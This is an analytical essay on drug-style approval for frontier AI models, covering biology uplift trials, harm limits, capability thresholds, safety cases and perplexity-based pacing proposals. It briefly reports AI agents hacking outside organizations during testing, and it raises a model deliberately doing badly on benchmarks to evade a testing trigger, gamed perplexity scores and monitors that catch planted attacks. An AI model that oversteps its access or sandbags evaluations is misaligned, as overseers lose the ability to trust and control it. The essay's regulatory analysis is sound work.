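Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, disclose more about what makes their models risky, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A regulator could require developers to compare a model's risk with both that of the most dangerous model now available and the level of risk at a fixed past date. It could also test all companies' models with the same setup and inspect their safeguards in confidence, which rivals can't do.

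In the hospital example, the regulator might allow each release to add at most 10 successes per 1,000, and all companies together to add at most 30 above the 2023 baseline. The new model would exceed the combined limit because it is 40 above the baseline. But the competitor's model is already 45 above it, so refusing the new one would do little to protect hospitals unless the regulator also required stronger safeguards on the competitor's model or had it withdrawn.

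## Testing whether a model helps people cause harm

The hospital example used invented success rates. To get real ones, researchers can run an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. They randomly give some people the model and others only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, then compare the groups' success rates. Researchers can't ask volunteers to attack a real hospital or make a weapon, so they use a proxy task, which requires similar skills but is harmless.

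Of the tests developers run on frontier models, an uplift trial is the most like a drug trial. It measures what people manage to do with a model's answers, not just the answers themselves, which is all a benchmark measures. Participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the model.

In an uplift trial for misuse, however, success at the task is the harm being measured. The developer hopes that both groups do equally well, so it benefits from the same mistakes that help a company in a noninferiority trial. For example, if people in the AI group hardly use the model, a dangerous model will look harmless.

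### 153 novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone with harmless materials, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

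The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. The AI group could choose among the leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

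The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

| Outcome | Difference with AI, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Growing cells | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
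| Producing a harmless virus | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. But the AI group did better on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group got that far. In an analysis devised after the results were in, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These models probably helped a little with individual steps, but the trial was too small to show whether they helped anyone finish.

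The result surprised most experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records. The median prediction was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% with AI and 30% without it.

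### Which increases the trial rules out

Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial to test whether AI helps. A regulator that limits how much AI may help people cause harm needs proof that the effect is within that limit, and this trial doesn't rule out a large increase.

The upper end of the interval for all three core tasks is 6.9 points. An increase of that size would slightly more than double the internet group's success rate of 6.6%. As a ratio, the upper end is 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success more than two and a half times as likely. The table shows how the trial would have done against several harm limits, and how many people a new trial would need for a 90% chance of passing if AI made no difference and 6.6% of each group succeeded.

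| Harm limit | Did the trial rule out a larger increase? | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Yes | 130 |
| 5 points | No | 520 |
| 3 points | No | 1,440 |
| Doubling of the success rate | No | 620 |

The researchers thought about 75 people per group would be enough because they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, and they calculate that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

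The analysis may also have understated the effect. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, which is normal in drug trials. Among the 128 who stayed, the AI group's lead in growing cells rose from 13.6 to 17.2 points and became statistically significant. The result for all three core tasks hardly changed.

A regulator choosing among the limits in the table has to know how success in the laboratory relates to harm outside it. For a rough answer, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3% if a future trial found that 5% of people succeeded with AI, 0.7% if it found 25%, and 1.3% if it found 50%.

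In these forecasts, the yearly risk rises almost linearly, by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra point of success. A government willing to accept an added risk of 0.1 percentage points a year, or one in a thousand, would therefore set the harm limit at 5 points. If an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, that added risk means an expected 100 deaths a year.

The forecasts are a weak basis for a limit. Before the trial, the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, and the same forecasters misjudged the trial's outcome. But a regulator that sets a limit without such an estimate is still guessing about deaths, and nobody can examine that guess.

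### Who takes part, and what they get

Novices are the obvious participants if the worry is that AI will give millions of people a skill that few now have. But experts start much closer to being able to cause a catastrophe, so a small amount of help could matter more. Trials with experts are harder to run, according to a senior researcher on the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Experts are hard to recruit, and success is hard to define when the task is original research.

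Researchers can compare people using the model with people who have internet access but no AI, though this comparison is becoming less realistic. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI anyway. Researchers can also compare the new model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design with a harmless programming task. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

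A trial with safeguards off measures what someone who stole the model or got past its safeguards could do, while a trial with safeguards on measures the product that most people get. The results can differ greatly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same model, with strong biology safeguards for the public and an application process for researchers who need Mythos. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 sent Opus 5, a less capable model, any biology requests with both peaceful and dangerous uses. A trial of Fable 5 with safeguards on would therefore have partly tested Opus 5. Regulators need the result without safeguards to know how much depends on them. They also need a separate test of how easily attackers can get past the safeguards.

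Participants also have to know how to get good answers from the model. In the laboratory trial, some people hardly used the AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed it an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped it find the problem. Heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells, but people chose how much to use the AI, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether using the AI more helps. A determined attacker could practice for months, so a trial should include people who have already shown that they can use the model well.

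The hardest choice is what to use as a proxy for a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, which made success easier than it would be for a real attacker, but they also allowed only eight weeks and banned outside help, which made it harder. The senior author, writing for METR, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

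Easier proxies can give a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer, reports that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Even the lower end of that interval would raise 5% to about 12%. If a regulator had set a limit of 5 percentage points for this test, the models would have clearly exceeded it. But answering questions is further from causing harm than laboratory work is. AI also made no clear difference on one of the tests, which required long answers about viruses.

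An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone. It was too small to produce a statistically significant result, but watching participants work helped the researchers identify points where safeguards might block misuse without blocking ordinary research.

### Results for models that nobody uses anymore

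In uplift trials, the product itself changes, whereas drug regulators worry that a comparator may not work as well as it did in past trials. According to an article written for METR, four new frontier models were released while the laboratory trial was running. Participants got access to two of them, GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published the results the following February and warned against using them to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

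There is direct evidence that newer models would help more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to examine a planning step in the DNA task that requires only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

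Many people never had a workable plan, so inexperience in the laboratory was only part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those serious mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better. These findings don't show how many people would now finish the tasks, since good advice can't prevent every laboratory mistake. But the improvement removes one of the main reasons to expect another null result.

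After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures look too low if bad advice was a major obstacle. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also caution against treating inexperience as protection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, because the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

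By September 2026, Anthropic had judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This is consistent with the 2025 trial, which tested weaker models and couldn't rule out a substantial effect even from those.

### How a developer uses the results

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for these weapons. The lower one concerns helping people with basic training make known weapons, and the higher one concerns new weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

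In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview with two uplift trials, probing by more than a dozen experts, and automated tests of particular skills. It measured uplift against the tools available in 2023. In the trials, trained biologists wrote plans with the model's help. *Section 2*, an online summary of the report, reports that plans in one trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Users of Opus 4.5 did better than users of Opus 4.6, which suggests that chance strongly affects these averages. In the other trial, every plan had critical flaws.

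Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model crossed the lower threshold, but applied the safeguards for that threshold anyway. This assigns the burden of proof as drug law does, because inconclusive evidence leads to more protection. The company concluded that the model did not cross the higher threshold.

As part of the evidence for that conclusion, experts graded the model's help from 0 to 4. If at least a third of them, and no fewer than three, had given a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a sign that the model might have crossed the higher threshold. Nobody gave a 4. If 13 experts took part, the share of all such experts who would give a 4 is probably below 21%, which is somewhat reassuring.

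Smaller panels provide much weaker evidence. In an outside review of the later decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the evaluations by people may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. If none of three experts gives a 4, the true share of experts who would give one could still be as high as 63%.

Anthropic has also changed the higher threshold. In April, it acknowledged that under "a very literal reading" of the wording, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help, and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold, and by September the company was asking whether a model could replace rare experts. The old wording was arguably too broad, and Anthropic was open about its plan to revise it. Even so, an AI developer shouldn't be able to reword a threshold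 after seeing that its model might fail, just as a drug company can't reword its margin after seeing that its product might fail.

These judgments have become less clear-cut as the models have improved. In June, Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 was below the higher threshold "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In late September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model below the threshold partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. Any mistake in the decision on Mythos 5.1 would therefore carry over to Opus 5.5.

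### What a regulator should ask for

Before the trial, the regulator should set the harm limit in points of added success on a named task, and specify the comparator and the participants' skill level. It should publish the estimate of harm behind the limit, as in the calculation that led to 5 points. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive, and the developer should have to keep the safeguards required for a model that exceeds the limit.

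Testing against a 5-point limit requires about 520 people per group if the model makes no difference, and about 870 if it adds one point, which is more realistic for a model that helps with individual steps. These figures depend on how many people succeed without AI. If 18.8% do, as Hong and colleagues originally expected, the test would need about 1,280 people per group even if the model makes no difference. The regulator should therefore require a pilot to measure that rate first.

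The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. At the same cost per person, a trial with two groups of 520 would cost about $13 million, though probably less because many costs are fixed. Companies paid far more for the heart trials of diabetes drugs. METR's author considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and suggests that companies could pool their contributions or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials.

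A larger trial can still miss an effect if the task is too hard for anyone to finish. The regulator could add a third group that gets help from an experienced human coach. If the coached group does no better than the internet group, the trial probably couldn't have detected useful help from an AI either.

Each result also needs an expiry date. The METR author proposes new trials about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests for models released in between. If results expired six months after a trial ended, the 2025 result would have expired four days after publication. Developers should therefore send results to the regulator as soon as they have them. The author also suggests a rolling trial, which could keep recruiting people and give them new models as they come out.

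A result should lapse early if a new model does much better on the planning steps that held people back, or if new tools make the old model easier to use. The developer would then have to keep strong safeguards until a new trial showed that it could relax them. The METR author limits the six-monthly schedule to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't tighten its safeguards after release, so the trial has to come first and the harm limit has to allow for better tools that others may build.

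## How well drug-style approval fits frontier models

An uplift trial copies the method of a drug trial, but drug regulators can rely on that method because of how drugs are used and sold. A company tests a drug for a stated disease against a comparator whose effect is known. Most of the harm falls on the patients who take the drug. The company sells the same tablets it tested, and it has years to finish the study.

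The table shows how far these five premises hold for a program that reads mammograms, a self-driving taxi and a frontier model.

| Premise | Mammogram program | Self-driving taxi | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Yes | Yes, if the approval names the roads and conditions | No |
| Comparator of known effect | Yes for accuracy, less so for health | Yes for injuries, barely for deaths | For some jobs, but rarely for severe harms |
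| Harm falls on the people in the trial | Mostly | Partly, but crashes are easy to trace | Often not |
| Product stays the same | Yes, if the developer freezes it | Between updates | The model can, but its tools change |
| Time to run the study | Yes | Yes for injuries | Rarely |

### Uses and comparators

Regulators approve a drug for particular diseases, though American doctors may prescribe it for others. A frontier model has no main use. The same model can summarize a contract, plan a laboratory experiment or look for a way into a company's network.

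Most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Assessors normally start with a product's intended use, but for a frontier model they also have to anticipate misuse. What the model can do also depends on the prompts, tools and other software that people combine with it. Most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

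A regulator can partly solve this problem by assessing the model separately from its uses. A triage tool built on a frontier model would still have to match competent triage nurses, like any other triage tool. The developer of the underlying model would separately test it for a short list of severe harms, such as helping amateurs make a virus. Because that list will always be incomplete, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that testers also search for unlisted dangers, and that the developer revise its risk estimates when they find one.

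The second premise fails mainly for severe harms. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because human drivers crash often enough to estimate a rate. Nobody has a comparable record of engineered epidemics, and a rival's model is a poor substitute because its effect on the risk is also unknown. For misuse, researchers can measure a comparator inside the trial, as they did with the internet-only group in the 2025 laboratory trial. They can't do this for loss of control because it has no baseline without AI.

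### Harm to people outside the trial

Drug trials detect side effects because researchers follow the people who take the drug, but the trials are much worse at detecting harm to anyone else. For example, heavy use of antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria, which can infect people who never took the drugs.

With frontier models, the main worry is that a few users will harm other people. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 10 million users would use it to attack a water system. A trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users has about a 1% chance of including even one of them, and the victims would be people outside the trial. Regulators have to test the dangerous ability directly, through uplift trials and hired attackers, and set the harm limit for the whole population rather than for users.

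A model can also do harm before anyone sells it, unlike an unapproved drug locked in a warehouse. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organizations during testing, so approval at the point of sale would have come too late to prevent it.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before training and one before deployment. The first can't depend on testing the new model, which doesn't exist yet. A regulator could instead examine the company's security and its results with the previous model, then predict how much stronger the next one will be. That is a much weaker basis for a decision than a trial, though it may be enough to refuse a company that can't protect its current model.

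### Changing products and slow studies

A developer can freeze a frontier model but not the tools people use with it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored far higher on puzzle games in one setup than in another. Campos and colleagues point to models that can read very long documents, which let an attacker supply knowledge the model never learned in training. A test of what the model already knows can then understate the danger. An approval should therefore cover the model together with its tools and safeguards, and it should lapse when much better tools appear.

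Drug-style approval assumes that a product will stay in use long enough for a trial to be useful, and this is the hardest assumption to make work for frontier models. The MASAI trial took almost five years to report its interval-cancer results, which were still useful because hospitals replace their mammogram software much less often than AI companies replace their models. The laboratory trial with novices took less than three months, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

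Campos and colleagues suggest doing as much as possible before training ends. The developer can set its risk limit, map out possible attacks, choose its thresholds and predict which safeguards it will need. It then only has to measure the finished model and search for unexpected dangers. But this preparation can't shorten the eight weeks that novices spend in a laboratory, so if a regulator needs that evidence before release, the release has to wait.

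### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine drug-style approval for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The paper defines approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on the results. It finds that this approach fits frontier AI poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain and can spread, and many companies may help to build and deploy one system. But it suggests that better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems.

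The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, took a more favorable view in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The report emphasized how much information the FDA gets by making companies study their products before selling them.

The diabetes rule led companies to run much larger heart trials. Companies pay for such trials because the regulator can keep their product off the market. Once a product is on sale, that pressure weakens, as the overdue confirmatory trials under accelerated approval show.

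The most obvious drawback of drug-style approval is delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slower progress but also describes the harm that waiting can do. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, some people will die because a model arrived late. However, researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so a 90-day delay would lose only what the new model would have added in that time. A regulator could reduce that loss further by giving hospitals and laboratories supervised access to the new model.

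Another danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. An AI regulator would depend on a handful of developers for access and much of its expertise. Those developers could also afford tests that a small rival could not, such as an uplift trial costing $13 million. Exempting models well below the frontier would protect most small companies, and the rest could share the cost of a trial. Leaving the decision to developers wouldn't solve the problem, because they would be judging their own products.

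Critics also ask what outcome the regulator would measure, and this objection is harder to answer. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that capability scores are inputs to an estimate of risk and do not measure harm. The scores leave out who might attack, which targets they would choose and what else they would need. An agency that approved models on scores alone could give the public false confidence, much as doctors once trusted heart drugs that corrected irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

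*Certified Safe* supports approval regulation but lists groundwork that governments should do before applying it to frontier models. It also notes that the FDA had authorized more than 800 AI medical devices by May 2024. Those devices show that an agency can review AI with a defined use, which is easier than reviewing frontier models. For frontier models, the case for requiring approval is strongest where a regulator can name the harm and test for it, and weakest for loss of control.

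### What the alternatives make a developer prove

Three other approaches are common in proposals for frontier AI. Each bases the decision mainly on a different claim, and each leaves some room for a comparative test.

| Approach | What the developer must prove | Where a comparative test fits |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-style approval | The product is not worse than its comparator by more than the margin, and it meets its harm limits | As the main evidence |
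| Capability threshold | The model lacks a dangerous ability, or has safeguards strong enough for it | To show that a new model is no more capable than one known to be below the threshold |
| Safety case | A structured argument that the system is safe in a given setting | To support one step of the argument |
| Absolute risk limit | The expected harm stays below a fixed level | To estimate how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success |

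Capability thresholds are the most developed of the three, because the leading companies already use them. To show that a model is below a threshold, a company has to put an upper bound on what the model can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that this is becoming difficult. A model that fails a hard test probably lacks the ability, but a model that passes every available test could be slightly above the threshold or far above it. One of its suggestions is to test models on unsolved problems. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, also worried in 2025 that capability tests were not mature enough for the role governments expected of them.

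Comparing a new model with an old one can help while the two are similar and researchers have studied the old one thoroughly. But any mistake about the old model carries over to the new one, and a series of small changes from model to model can add up to one well above the threshold.

A safety case is more flexible than drug-style approval. A developer that wants to let a coding agent work inside a hospital's network might argue that the agent can't reach patient records, that a monitoring program would catch it if it tried, and that staff could shut it down in time. A comparative test could show that the monitor catches at least as many planted attacks as the hospital's current one.

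The developer writes the safety case, however, and may leave out the failure that actually occurs. Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases don't try to cover every route to harm or estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. Long arguments are also weaker than they look. If a case depends on ten independent steps, each 95% likely to be sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%.

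An absolute risk limit addresses the public's main question, how much harm to expect. The American aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues calculate is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. For AI, they suggest starting with a described event and a probability, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Regulators should ideally choose the figure through a democratic process.

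A developer can't measure such a probability directly, so Campos and colleagues convert it into two things the developer can measure, how capable the model is and how well its safeguards work. Once the regulator sets the risk limit, each level of capability requires a minimum level of protection.

In a simplified example with invented figures, attackers make 100 serious attempts a year to damage a power grid with a model's help, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success if the model has no safeguards. That would mean two successful attacks a year on average. If the limit is one successful attack every ten years, the safeguards must stop 95% of attempts. If the next model doubles the success rate to 4%, they must stop 97.5%.

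An uplift trial could estimate the success rate, and hired attackers could test the safeguards, but the number of attempts is a guess. Doubling that number has the same effect as doubling the success rate. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist for the most severe risks, so developers may have to limit the model's capability instead.

The regulator must also decide whether a risk limit applies to each model or to all models combined, since many small risks can add up to a large one. Touzet and colleagues find that nuclear power, aviation and other risky industries combine risk estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Developers can't yet give comparable guarantees for frontier models, because nobody designed the models' inner workings by hand or fully understands them.

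### Amodei's plan for testing and waiting

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law that would require frontier developers to undergo risk assessments, outside testing and scrutiny by evaluators who work inside the companies. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

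In *AI*, an investor's newsletter, Parekh (2026) calls the testing rules close to a license to train. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power because they reward companies for making models safer. Under this part of the plan, an agency would compare a model's abilities with a threshold and check whether its safeguards meet the requirements for that level.

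The waiting period for "much stronger" models also requires a threshold and a baseline for comparison. If the wait applied to any model that gained at least 5 points over its predecessor on some capability scale, a company could train ten models that each gained 4 points and never have to wait, although the last would be 40 points above the starting level. This is the same problem as biocreep and has the same remedy, which is for the company to compare each new model with the last one that went through a full wait.

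A waiting period is useful only if the developer has to show something by the end of it. Sixty days would just cover the eight weeks of laboratory work in the 2025 trial, but not recruitment or analysis. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days. That is long enough for automated tests and some expert probing. Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure it against theft and improve its alignment.

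Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but their support doesn't rebut Sacks's charge, since a rule can favor all the leading companies over newcomers.

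A regulator would test the charge of capture by comparing the law's burden on Anthropic with its burden on a smaller rival. Fixed testing costs favor Anthropic. But the wait and the power to block training would fall mainly on companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, and Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. So the plan as a whole doesn't look like a simple attempt to keep rivals out. The danger of capture is greater in details such as the thresholds, which Anthropic shouldn't write.

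### A limit based on perplexity

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit, so the burden of proof would be on them, as in drug law. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, but Parekh notes that OpenAI names no government role or means of enforcement.

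The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gave every correct next token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2. If it gave each a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm, also called pretraining loss:

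log-perplexity = −(average of ln p), where p is the probability given to each correct token

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

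The limit would have to be very precise. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own unpublished code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would have taken about 11 months to cross Pachocki's range at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one.

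This measure compares a model's predictions with a fixed text. It doesn't compare models with people, although OpenAI's stated aim is to limit AI relative to them. It also covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding successful answers or actions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

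The objection about gaming is also sound. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, so they would need to inspect the training data and methods, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

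Even honest measurements can mislead when companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,400. If one splits the passage into 1,400 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.7. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, if both companies use the same text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could supply that text fairly easily.

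Larsen and colleagues are more worried about progress that companies discover but don't use. If researchers keep finding better training methods while a limit is in force, a company could catch up very quickly once the limit is lifted or broken, and thieves could use the methods sooner. They still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would provide more time and could be improved. They would also prefer to restrict research on training methods.

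Perplexity would be more useful for deciding which models need closer testing than for proving that any model is safe. A regulator could measure every company's new model on the same private text and require full tests for any model that did markedly better than the last fully tested one. Finished models would need a second trigger to catch gains from reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible method, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, even for models that took different tests. But a company could avoid that trigger too if its model deliberately did badly on the benchmarks.
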